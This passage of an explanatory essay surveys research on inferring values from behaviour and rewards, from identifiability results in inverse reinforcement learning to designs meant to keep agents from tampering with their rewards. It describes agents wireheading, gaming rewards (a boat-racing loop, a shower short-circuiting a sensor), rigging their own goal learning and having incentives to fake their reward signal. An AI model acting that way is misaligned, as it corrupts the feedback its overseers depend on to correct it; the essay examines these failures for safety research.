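The total is still 1, but the ground beans now look like the valuable part and the coffee looks unpleasant. She still drinks it because throwing the ground beans away, which used to give 0, now gives 0 + 0 − 5 = −5. She would grind the beans and drink the coffee every morning whether she loved coffee, or loved grinding but disliked coffee and hated waste even more, so the observer can't tell which is true.

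*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, by Ng, Harada and Russell, proves that potential shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment. Any other change, except multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, might alter the best behaviour in some environment.

### What different data leave open

Real people sometimes choose the worse option, and how often they do so can show an observer how strongly they prefer the better one. Suppose the woman is noisily rational, meaning that she makes small mistakes often and large ones rarely, according to a known formula. If she picks tea over coffee one time in three, a standard version of the formula gives coffee a value 0.7 units higher than tea. If she picks tea one time in ten, the difference is 2.2 units. A perfect chooser would pick coffee every time in both cases, so the observer would learn only that she prefers coffee.

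*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how much several kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function, assuming unlimited data of each kind. A perfect agent's choices are consistent with any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best, such as raising the best action's reward from 1 to 1,000. A noisily rational agent's choices rule out most of these changes but still allow potential shaping.

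They also allow an observer to move reward between the possible results of a single action. Suppose a machine dispenses light or dark roast with equal probability, and the woman values each at 1. An observer who sees only how often she uses the machine could equally well conclude that she values light roast at −100 and dark roast at 102, since the average is 1 either way.

Skalse and colleagues show that even if she rated every morning as a whole, with perfect accuracy, her ratings could not rule out potential shaping in which the starting situation has a potential of 0. For example, rewards of 0 and 1 give the morning the same rating as rewards of 5 and −4. Comparisons between pieces of behaviour, which chatbot developers rely on, also leave some differences between rewards undetected.

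These gaps are often harmless. A robot that only has to make coffee as the woman would can use any reward function with the same best actions as hers. But a harmless gap can become harmful when something changes. Suppose a new machine dispenses light roast 90% of the time. Its coffee is still worth 1 to her on average. Under the mistaken reward function, its average value is 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 102 = −79.8, and a robot that relied on that function would work hard to keep her away from the machine. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities have changed, a reward function that fitted all the old behaviour could assign any average reward at all. Their result requires rewards to depend on how an action turns out, as people's values presumably do.

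### Two environments, or a deadline

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain the ambiguity by counting. Suppose there are ten situations with four possible actions in each, which makes 40 unknown rewards. The observer learns how often the agent takes each action, but the four frequencies in each situation must add up to 1, so this gives only 30 independent facts. That leaves ten numbers undetermined, one for each situation. They prove that these can be taken to be the values of the ten situations, and that any values are compatible with the behaviour.

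The problem is that a choice depends on immediate and future reward together. An observer can separate them by looking at someone who weighs the future differently. Suppose grinding the beans also takes effort worth −0.5, so that the coffee lover's rewards are −0.5 and 1, and the grinding lover's are 4.5 and −4. If they are patient, each gets a total of 0.5 and grinds. If a reward one step away counts for 40% as much, the coffee lover gets −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1 and doesn't grind, while the grinding lover gets 4.5 − 1.6 = 2.9 and still does.

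A deadline can have the same effect. If the woman has to leave for the airport as soon as the beans are ground, wanting to drink coffee gives her no reason to grind them.

Cao and colleagues show that an observer can determine rewards up to a constant from two agents that share those rewards but have different discount rates or act in different enough environments. The constant doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves every choice unchanged. In the example with ten situations, adding the second agent gives 40 equations with 20 unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove something similar for a single agent with a deadline, if its actions have varied enough effects and the observer knows what the final situation is worth.

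For agents that choose perfectly, observing behavior in one extra environment may not be enough to determine their reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh describe an observer who can put an agent in any environment. The number of environments the observer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations, so doubling the situations adds a roughly fixed number of environments.

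This is consistent with potential shaping working in every environment, because the two results make different assumptions about what a reward can depend on. Suppose the grinder is broken. If the woman's 4.5 is for pressing the button, she will keep pressing it, and the observer will know that she isn't doing it for the coffee. If it is for having ground beans, she gets nothing from a broken grinder and behaves like a coffee lover. Cao and colleagues assume that a reward depends only on the situation and the action, which rules out the second possibility. Ng, Harada and Russell allow rewards to depend on the result, so a new environment with the same discount rate can't remove the ambiguity in their setting.

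The assumptions are also hard to meet when the agents are people. The observer has to know how patient each person is, how their mistakes arise, and that they share the same rewards. It would be hard to show that two people have the same values without already knowing what those values are. Watching one person in two environments avoids this problem, but moving to another country or losing a job may change what she values as well as what she can do.

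### An agent that makes mistakes

A woman who says that health matters to her but orders chips most evenings may not be choosing well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what such behaviour shows if the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is the planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both p and R.

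At least three kinds of pair fit her orders perfectly. She might be rational and like chips. She might be anti-rational, always picking the option she rates lowest, and hate chips the most. Or her planner might make her order chips out of habit, whatever her rewards are, in which case she could value anything. Since a planner can in principle turn any reward function into any behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that behaviour alone places no limits on R.

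Observing a person in more environments can't show whether she is perfectly rational with reward function R or perfectly anti-rational with reward function −R, because she would act the same way in every environment and at every level of patience. A helper who gets the sign wrong will give her the outcomes she values least.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the anti-rational chip hater, because turning a rational account into an anti-rational one takes only two short instructions, one to reverse the rewards and one to reverse the choices. The account with the indifferent planner is also short. Suppose the shortest description of everything the woman would do takes 1,000 bits. Any correct pair of planner and rewards, plus a short instruction of, say, 10 bits, generates her behaviour, so no correct pair can take less than 990. "She does all this whatever her rewards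 are" takes the same 1,000 bits plus perhaps 20 more, which makes it at most 30 bits longer than the true account.

In the compression test that Wentworth and Lorell proposed, a 30-bit difference in length between two accounts would mean odds of about a billion to one in favour of the shorter one. But a difference this small can depend on the language used to write the accounts, and more data won't widen it, because all the accounts predict the woman's behaviour perfectly.

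Armstrong and Mindermann also think that a reasonable account of a person would be longer than the silly ones, because it would have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, a difference that a full account would have to include. People also disagree about what is rational in choices like Allais's gambles, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. The claim that the reasonable account is longer is only a conjecture, but their main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because we can't use simplicity to choose between the accounts even if they are only nearly tied.

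### What the replies assume

People judge each other's values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that we share assumptions we didn't learn purely from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a plausible reward function or roughly rational behaviour. The assumption that people usually choose what they value, for example, would be enough to rule out the anti-rational chip hater.

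It wouldn't settle whether chips are something the woman values or a weakness. Suppose she orders chips on eight evenings out of ten, and two observers each start with even odds on whether she values chips or health more. The first assumes that people choose what they value more 70% of the time. The second assumes that evenings are tempting, so that people who value chips more order them 90% of the time, and people who value health more still order them 70% of the time. The odds in favour of chips are then

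first observer: (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁸ × (0.3 ÷ 0.7)² ≈ 161 to 1,

second observer: (0.9 ÷ 0.7)⁸ × (0.1 ÷ 0.3)² ≈ 0.83 to 1.

The first observer is almost certain that she values chips more, while the second leans slightly towards health. More data makes them disagree more strongly. After 100 evenings with the same proportion of chips, the second observer's odds that she values health more are over six to one, and the first is even more certain that she values chips more.

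Armstrong and Mindermann mention work by Evans and colleagues, who infer both people's preferences and specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. This is better than assuming that all mistakes are random, but the researchers have to decide in advance which patterns count as biases. If they include a weakness for chips in the evening, they may attribute eating chips to that bias rather than to a preference.

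Another reply is that a planner that runs completely backwards is unlikely to have evolved, because animals that reliably chose the worst option would starve or get eaten. This is a good reason to reject a reversed account of hunger or pain, provided that what people value is at least roughly related to survival. Armstrong and Mindermann are right that human goals differ from what evolution selects for, but a rough match would be enough to rule out total reversal. The argument is much less useful for working out how someone feels about chips, the priesthood or her career.

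An observer could also look inside the agent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. If she wants money, she is calling because she has judged from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win a lot of money, she is calling because she has judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. The same action fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites.

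If Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called when those chances were good or bad. But this works only if the quantity labelled "probability of winning" actually represents that. Brains don't have labels, so a neuroscientist would first have to work out what Alice's brain activity represents, probably by comparing it with what she sees and does, and assuming that she is at least fairly sensible.

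### When the rewards are visible

Seeing rewards as they arrive helps in one important way. An observer who records 0 for grinding and 1 for drinking can immediately reject 5 and −4. But on the evidential reading, rewards aren't the values themselves. A simple version of the relationship is

reward = value + bias + interference,

where bias is a lasting quirk of the reward system, such as an insect reflex, and interference is something temporary, such as free cake. The observer sees only the total. A reward of 2 could be 2 + 0 + 0, or 0.5 + 0 + 1.5, or −1 + 3 + 0.

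Experiments can separate some of these. The teacher could go without cake for a few afternoons to see roughly how much it had been adding, although any disappointment at missing it would confuse the result. The man who ate ant larvae could try rice shaped like larvae. If the rice disgusts him just as much, he is reacting to how the food looks. But he would still have to decide whether that dislike is a bias or one of his values.

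Armstrong and Mindermann's three accounts also have counterparts here. The teacher may value teaching and have rewards that follow her values, dislike teaching and have rewards that are the opposite of her values, or have rewards unrelated to her values. De Font-Reaulx's condition for learning the right values, that the signal must equal basic value on average, rules out the last two. But this condition is an assumption, like "people usually choose what they value", and no sequence of rewards could confirm it. His Bayesian agent also needs an assumption of this kind, because it can't update on a reward without already having a view of how likely that reward would be under each possible set of values.

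### The box and the camera

The ambiguity matters more if the agent can affect its own rewards. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. They argue that it can never separate the reward signal from what the signal is about. If people send it a large reward because something pleased them, it may conclude that sending the reward pleased them.

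Suppose a box displays a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. While the camera has a clear view of the box, the rewards fit both "the number on the box matters" and "what the camera sees matters", and more rewards collected under the same conditions can't show which is right.

The agent could hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0. It should then receive 0 if the reward comes straight from the box, or 1 if the reward comes from what the camera sees. It will receive 1, because the camera reads the card. An agent that only wants to predict and maximise its rewards needs no further evidence, and should keep the card where it is.

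An evidential agent must also consider the possibility that the number on the box is what matters and the camera only reports it, in which case the card has produced a false report. This possibility also predicts a reward of 1. Suppose the agent began with a probability of 0.4 that the reward comes straight from the box, 0.3 that the camera's view is what matters, and 0.3 that the box matters and the camera reports it. The test with the card rules out the first possibility and raises the other two to 0.5 each. Repeating the test a thousand times doesn't change these probabilities, because both remaining possibilities predict the same reward every time.

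The agent can't tell from its rewards which account is right, so the one it favours depends on what it believed at the start. If it prefers simpler accounts, it might favour the one in which people care about what the camera sees, since that account has one part fewer. If the extra part takes 5 bits to describe, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the simpler account. But an agent that knows how people use instruments might think they are far more likely to care about what the box measures than about what a camera sees.

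Cohen and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity gives the agent an incentive to intervene in its own reward. Even an agent that thinks the camera's view probably isn't what matters could have this incentive. Suppose it thinks there is only a 10% chance that the camera's view is what matters, and the box usually shows 0.6. Putting up the card would gain 0.4 if the camera's view is what matters, or 0.04 on average. If the box is what matters, the card gains nothing and takes a little of the agent's attention away from improving the world. As long as the resulting loss is below about 0.044, putting up the card is worthwhile on average, since 0.9 × 0.044 ≈ 0.04. A sufficiently capable agent might well be able to put up the card and still improve the world with little loss. But if the card also hides problems that the agent needs to know about, the loss could be much higher.

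The claim that "no observation can refute" the wrong conclusion seems too strong if the agent is trying to learn what pleases people. When it puts up the card, they will probably shout at it and try to take the card away, which would be surprising if they had only wanted the camera to see a 1. An agent that treats protests as evidence of displeasure should therefore become more confident that the box matters. The claim is much easier to defend for an agent whose only evidence about its goal is the reward itself. Cohen and colleagues also say the argument depends on a few assumptions, and how the agent interprets protests depends on its design.

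People face a version of this problem. A father feels good when his daughter laughs. He might find, by listening to a recording of her laughter, that the sound alone produces some of the feeling, but he still wouldn't know whether he values her happiness or just the sound. He would probably say that the thought of swapping her for a recording horrifies him. His horror is relevant evidence, but to rely on it he has to assume that it reflects his values better than his enjoyment of the recording does.

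### More evidence, or no single answer

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out possibilities the other leaves open. Within a single environment, however, most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities, so collecting several may help less than it seems to.

The anti-rational account becomes harder to believe as more kinds of evidence agree. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a woman's choices run opposite to her values, and the same chance for her feelings and for what she says. If these are independent, the chance that all three are reversed is one in a million. But each 1% is an assumption that none of the three kinds of evidence can justify by itself, and the three may not be independent. For example, parents who always wanted their daughter to be a barrister may lead her to choose law, feel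 proud of it and say she loves it.

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, thinks there is no single set of true values hidden inside a person. His series *Reducing Goodhart* is named after Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people try hard to maximise it. Steiner thinks the usual explanation of the law, as a gap between a proxy and someone's true values, assumes too much. Anyone who infers values from people has to make choices, such as what to count as part of the person and what to do when she says different things on different days.

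If Steiner is right, a helper doesn't have to identify a single reward function. It can keep several reasonable accounts of a woman and do what is good under all of them, such as giving her coffee in the morning. Where the accounts conflict, or the situation is unlike any they have been tested on, it can ask her or leave things as they are. Someone still has to decide which accounts are reasonable, because no action would be good under both the rational account and its exact opposite. His position still needs normative assumptions, but they don't have to be strong enough to single out one answer.

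Steiner can still say that the disappointed barrister was wrong about her values if she was wrong on every reasonable account of them. But where reasonable accounts differ, as they do for the heroin addict, there may be no further fact about what the person values, and the addict would have to decide about treatment without one.

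## How can an agent infer values from a reward signal it can affect?

An agent that can hold a card in front of its own camera can choose what evidence it gets about its goal. Since at least 2011, researchers have been trying to design agents that learn their goals from experience without having an incentive to tamper with that experience.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposed an agent that is unsure which utility function to maximise. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. As LessWrong's *value learning* page explains, Dewey worried that an ordinary reinforcement learner would maximise its particular rewards even where these diverge from what people value. His agent instead considers a large pool of utility functions and gives each one a probability. *Value learners & wireheading* describes how it chooses an action a:

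value of a = Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h).

Here h is a possible history of everything the agent does and observes, and U is a utility function. The agent judges each history by what it would believe about its goal if that history happened.

The essay's example is a drone that can take a sandwich to your home or your workplace. Suppose the drone assigns a 70% probability to your being at home, and delivering to the right place is worth 1. Flying straight to your home is then worth 0.7. Phoning you first subtracts 0.1 but ensures that the drone goes to the right place, so it is worth 0.9. But suppose the drone treats whatever address an app shows as your location, and it can edit the app. Then it can enter whichever address is closer.

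### An agent that takes its rewards at face value

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) applied the idea to rewards. In its model, a person with the true utility function looks at the state of the world, s, and issues a reward equal to the utility of s. For example, a chess judge issues 1 if the agent has won and −1 if it has lost. The agent sees only a number r, which may differ from the judge's number if, say, the agent has rewired its own sensor.

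The agent has two sets of beliefs. B contains its predictions about which state each action will lead to and what reward it will see there. C contains its beliefs about which utility function is the true one. When it sees a reward, it crosses out every utility function that would have given a different number and rescales the rest:

C(u | s, r) = C(u) ÷ C(r | s) if u(s) = r, and 0 otherwise,

where C(r | s) is the total prior probability of the functions that give s the number r. It then picks the action with the highest value of

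V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s),

where the sum covers every state, reward and utility function.

This agent uses reward only as evidence, but Everitt and Hutter prove that it makes the same choices as an ordinary reward maximiser. After the update, only functions with u(s) = r remain, so the agent's estimate of the state's value always equals the reward it saw. V(a) is therefore the expected reward, and the agent will wirehead whenever a reward maximiser would.

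### Two hypotheses and a lever

Suppose a household robot thinks there is an 80% chance that its owner wants the flat cleaned and a 20% chance that she wants the robot to sit still and be quiet. Doing what she wants is worth 1 and doing the other thing is worth 0. There is also a lever that makes the reward read 1 for as long as the robot holds it down, and the robot can't clean while holding it. The value of each action depends on how the robot learns:

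| Action | Takes every reward at face value | The same, with a constraint | Knows what the lever does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sit still | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sit still and hold the lever | 1 | not allowed | 0.2 |

The first robot holds the lever. It expects to see a reward of 1 while sitting still, which would convince it that its owner wants quiet and that sitting still is perfect. It does this even though it currently thinks she probably wants the flat cleaned. Everitt and Hutter's own example is a chess program that is two-thirds sure that losing is bad, but loses on purpose with its sensor stuck at 1, which convinces it that losing is good.

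Their remedy is to restrict what the agent may do. It may take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to, its prediction of the reward matches what its beliefs about utility imply:

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every r.

Cleaning passes because the robot estimates an 80% chance that it will receive a reward of 1 and the same chance that cleaning is worth 1. Holding the lever fails because the robot is certain it will receive a reward of 1 but estimates only a 20% chance that sitting still is worth 1.

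Any action that passes leaves the agent's beliefs about utility unchanged on average:

Σ_r B(r | s) C(u | s, r) = C(u).

The robot can still learn. If it cleans, its probability that the owner wants cleaning will go to 1 or 0, but the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which is where it started. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Seeing milk should tell you that there is milk, but deciding to look shouldn't. With the constraint, the value of an action reduces to

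V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

which doesn't contain the reward at all.

The third robot needs no constraint. It knows the lever produces a 1 whatever its owner wants, so a 1 is no evidence of what she wants, and the robot's probability that she wants quiet stays at 0.2. This is explaining away, as with the hot-water bottle and the thermometer. Everitt and Hutter discuss such an agent in an appendix and think it would probably solve the problem. They prefer the constraint because they fear designers could rarely specify how every state of the world distorts the reward, especially if the agent is a neural network whose internal states the designers can't read.

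### What the constraint assumes and costs

With the constraint, the designer doesn't have to list which actions count as tampering, but the agent's beliefs about utility and about reward have to agree wherever the signal hasn't been tampered with. If the designer writes 0.8 into the robot's beliefs about utility, but the robot expects cleaning to bring a reward of 1 only 79% of the time, the constraint rules out cleaning as well as tampering. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether an approximate match would be enough.

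One way to get a match is to find a few states where the signal is certainly accurate and calculate C from the agent's predictions there. In a toy experiment with 20 states, ten possible utility functions and seven levels of reward, two well-chosen states of this kind were enough. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where its sensor was stuck at the maximum. The constrained agent avoided these states, and under most settings its only permitted actions led to states with an accurate signal. The result confirms the algebra, but the agent could go directly to any state and already had accurate predictions.

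The constraint can also rule out useful actions. Suppose the robot has to unplug the reward sensor to clean behind it, and the sensor reads 1 while unplugged. The constrained robot leaves the dust because the reading would shift its beliefs. The robot that understands how the sensor works cleans behind it and ignores the reading.

Everitt and Hutter also assume that the reward signal stays accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it, so a child who wedges the lever down would still mislead the constrained robot. Their proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and they list longer sequences of actions as an open problem.

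### When some rewards are simply wrong

The robot that understands its lever seems to be the best of the three, but how would it come to understand the lever? *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that know some of their rewards may be wrong but don't know which. Rewards can be wrong even without tampering. In one of the paper's examples, a program in a boat-racing game circles a lagoon hitting the same targets, which earns it a high score while it loses every race. In another, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

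"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the true rewards. The paper's first result is that if any true rewards and any errors in the observed rewards are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof compares two worlds where the robot sees the same rewards but the true rewards are opposite. Suppose the robot sees a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes a cake. These readings might both be correct, or they might be reversed, so that baking is worth 1 and showering 0. The robot can't tell which world it is in, so it behaves the same way in both. If it always showers, it gets the full reward in one world and none in the other, for a worst-case regret of 1 per step. If it tosses a coin each time, its regret is 0.5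 per step in both worlds, and no strategy has a lower worst case. This is the same ambiguity as with the woman who might hate chips and always choose what she hates.

The second result is a bigger problem for the view that reward is evidence of underlying values. Everitt and colleagues assume that only a few states give wrong rewards, that good states are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even then, an agent that uses reward purely as evidence can do as badly as one that maximises the reward signal. Its average regret can be as high as 1 − 1/n when n states might give wrong rewards, which is 0.99 for a hundred states.

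Suppose the agent has visited every state and settled on the one it thinks is best. It could have seen exactly the same rewards in a world where that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward, while another corrupt state has the highest. Everitt and colleagues conclude that using reward as evidence is "no magic bullet".

This is a worst case, and an agent with accurate beliefs about errors could do much better on average. Suppose that out of 1,000 states, ten faulty ones show a reward of 1 but are really worth 0, and five others show a 1 correctly. An agent that knows these numbers expects a state showing 1 to be worth only 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33, so it prefers a state showing 0.95. A reward maximiser can't use this information, so the evidential agent has an advantage. But the evidential agent has to know roughly how errors arise, and it can't learn this from the rewards alone.

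### A second opinion, or a lottery

An ordinary reinforcement learner can find out how rewarding the shower is only by standing in it, where its sensor fails. The first remedy is to let it learn about the shower from somewhere else, for example by asking someone in the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can assess every state either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q different places, where q is the maximum number of places that give false readings. For instance, if two places are faulty, assessments from five places will include at least three correct ones, and the agent can go with the majority.

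They think stories and careful human evaluations could realistically meet this condition, because people can describe or judge almost any situation from almost anywhere. Watching what a person does is less reliable because it mostly provides information about nearby situations. In one of their examples, a robot always misperceives a person's actions in one particular place, concludes that she likes it there, and stays.

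People learn what they value in several of these ways at once, from pleasure and pain, other people's behaviour, stories and their parents' judgements. That might help explain why most people avoid heroin. They hear about its effects while sober, so they don't have to rely on how it feels.

The theorem covers errors that depend on where the agent is when it asks, but not errors that depend on what it asks about. For example, if everyone in a house is too polite to say they dislike the robot's cakes, asking them in different rooms won't correct the error. Everitt and colleagues accept that irrational people and biased stories require other assumptions.

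The second remedy, quantilisation, is to pick at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of picking the state with the highest. Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt and good states are as common as Everitt and colleagues assume. With a threshold of about 0.968, roughly 32 states qualify. The chance of picking the corrupt one is about 3%, so the agent's average true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968 ≈ 0.94. Its regret is therefore at most about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the other two agents.

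One test of this used a grid of 25 squares. One square had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and up to four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9. With four goals, a standard learner averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of about 0.01. An agent that chose at random among squares with an observed reward of at least 0.8 got a true reward of about 0.77, though this varied a lot between runs. With one goal, the same agent got a true reward of 0.05, and lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised this to 0.38.

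Choosing at random among the highest-scoring plans therefore works only if most of those plans are good. That might be true of a simple robot with one faulty shower. But a very capable agent might think of hundreds of ways to interfere with its reward, and a random choice could then easily pick one of them.

### Choosing which parent to ask

So far the true reward has been a fixed fact that the agent might get wrong. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider agents whose actions can also affect which goal they end up with. In their example, a child asks one parent whether she should become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as her goal. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and as a doctor 1, because banking is easier.

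If the parents always agree, asking either of them simply reveals a fact, and the child can't affect what it is. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Formally, the environment μ fixes the probability of each goal R, and the child's history h matters only as evidence about the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

Now suppose the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor". She can choose her goal by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. She would ask her mother even if doing so lowered her reward by 1 under either goal, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 she expects from asking her father. Yet asking her father would have been the better choice by the standards of either goal.

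Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a grid version of this problem, in which every step reduces the reward by 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent still walked over to ask her and earned 9.5, although going straight to the money would have earned 9.9 under the banker goal. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent asked neither and went for the money. Until it asked, its reward averaged the banker and doctor rewards, so this earned 4.9. Under the doctor goal, which either parent would have given it, the same behavior would have earned −0.1.

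A process is unriggable if nothing the agent does can change the goal it expects to end up with on average. This is close to Everitt and Hutter's constraint, which they based on a principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). The principle extends a fact about ordinary evidence: if you already know you will be convinced of something tomorrow, you should believe it today. The agent that avoided both parents broke this rule, since it knew what they would say but acted as if it didn't.

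But an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can press a button that will make it want the other side to win instead. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will want white to win, so pressing the button doesn't change its goal on average. The agent presses it because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

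Armstrong had found a similar gap in 2015 and proposed a stronger condition, under which the agent's actions must not change what it expects to believe about its goal, given any particular fact. This rules out pressing the button, because when the coin lands heads, the agent will want white to win if it leaves the button alone and black to win if it presses it. But Armstrong wasn't sure how to build an agent that met the condition, or whether it was too strict to be useful.

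Armstrong and colleagues suggest another way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone will write on paper and put in an envelope in an hour's time could write the paper itself. If you instead tell it to maximise whatever someone would have written if you had never turned it on, writing the paper itself doesn't help, because that paper isn't evidence of what would have happened without the agent.

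The drawback is that the designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking someone. Armstrong and colleagues think that any process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious problem because designers who aren't sure they have specified the right goal will want to correct it later.

### Would a rational agent wirehead?

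De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational agent that treats reward as evidence wouldn't wirehead, because wireheading would mean deliberately creating misleading evidence about its own aim. The lever example supports him. The robot that understood the lever valued holding it no more than sitting still, and if it had further decisions to make, holding the lever would only deprive it of useful information. The robot that treated its rewards as accurate did wirehead, but it wasn't fully rational, because it ignored something it knew about its own evidence.

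Rationality alone won't keep an agent away from the lever, though. Suppose the robot understands evidence perfectly well but is 90% sure that the lever does nothing. It leans on the lever while recharging and sees a reward of 1. Its probability that its owner wants quiet rises from 0.2 to

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.71,

so it prefers to stay where it is. It has no wish to deceive itself, but its owner still has a dirty flat and a robot sitting on a lever. It could correct the mistake by sitting somewhere else for a minute and checking the reward, which is the kind of second opinion that Everitt and colleagues recommend.

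The argument also requires an aim that the agent can't change. De Font-Reaulx assumes such an aim by treating basic value as fixed. If heroin can overwrite people's values, as Wentworth thinks, then an addict's later rewards wouldn't be misleading. Someone could still refuse the drug by judging it by her present values. But Armstrong shows that an agent that always judges its future choices by its present values has a reason to avoid learning better ones. The agent would need to distinguish experiences that teach it something from those that merely change it, and it can't do so just by treating reward as evidence.

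Finally, the agent has to be confident that the signal isn't what matters. As with the box and the camera, even a small probability that it is could make tampering worthwhile if tampering has almost no downside.

There don't seem to be any published experiments from 2025 or 2026 in which an agent that infers its goal from rewards could also tamper with them. Recent tests of ordinary reinforcement learning suggest that removing the incentive to wirehead may not be enough. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents that could earn a strictly capped amount of reward by relieving their own simulated needs. In both tasks tried, the agents, which were trained with a common algorithm called PPO, relieved their needs and left the task unsolved, even though solving it would have earned more reward at every setting checked. They returned to the task when resetting the signal carried a modest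 penalty. Nine of the study's pre-registered hypotheses failed, so its explanation of the behaviour is less certain than the observation that it occurred. But these agents wireheaded even though it earned them less reward, so a proof that an ideal agent has no reason to wirehead may not apply to a trained one.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) recommends a more traditional precaution: designing systems so that agents can't gain control of their reward signals, whatever they believe about those signals.

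### Would it avoid irreversible acts?

De Font-Reaulx suggests that an agent with doubts about its reward signal would avoid irreversible acts, but this holds only while the doubts last. After one rewarding afternoon, the teacher had almost no reason left to delay signing a contract for life. A faulty signal can also make an agent confident in a wrong conclusion. If the teacher overlooked the free cake, she would become more certain with every afternoon, and eventually she would sign even if waiting had only a small disadvantage.

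Some ways of making an agent safe to correct also remove its reason to wait. Armstrong designed an agent that is indifferent to having its goal changed. When it switches from utility function u to v, it receives a compensating constant, so that its total becomes

v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch fails).

The agent expects to gain nothing by causing or preventing a change in its values, so it has no reason to manipulate the people who decide whether to make one. But Armstrong points out that it would also sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. If it wants a tidy room today, it will throw out a pile of papers even if it expects to care about them tomorrow.

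An agent that can rig its own learning may even rush into an irreversible act. In the grid experiment, reaching the money ended the episode. The agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" could have asked first, but it went straight for the money because asking either parent would have left it with a goal that yielded less reward.

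## What is a reward written or given by a person evidence of?

When the shower short-circuits the house robot's sensor, nobody intends the resulting reading of 1. But a person who writes a reward function for the robot, or presses a button to praise it, chooses the number for a reason, and what the number is evidence of depends on that reason. If she gives something a reward of zero, she might think it is harmless, or she might never have thought about it.

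### The lava that Alice forgot

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the gold quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava. Her function has no penalty for lava, so if the robot follows the function literally, it will drive straight into the lava.

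In inverse reward design, the robot instead treats the function Alice wrote as an observation about what she wants, and interprets it in the light of the environment she wrote it for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Let w* be the true weights on things like grass and speed, and w̃ the weights Alice wrote down. Then

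P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training).

The number β stands for how good Alice is at designing rewards. If β is 0, she picks a function at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ̃) ÷ Z(w*),

where φ̃ describes the average behaviour that w̃ produces in training, such as how much grass the robot crosses. Z(w*) adds up the same exponential for every function Alice could have written.

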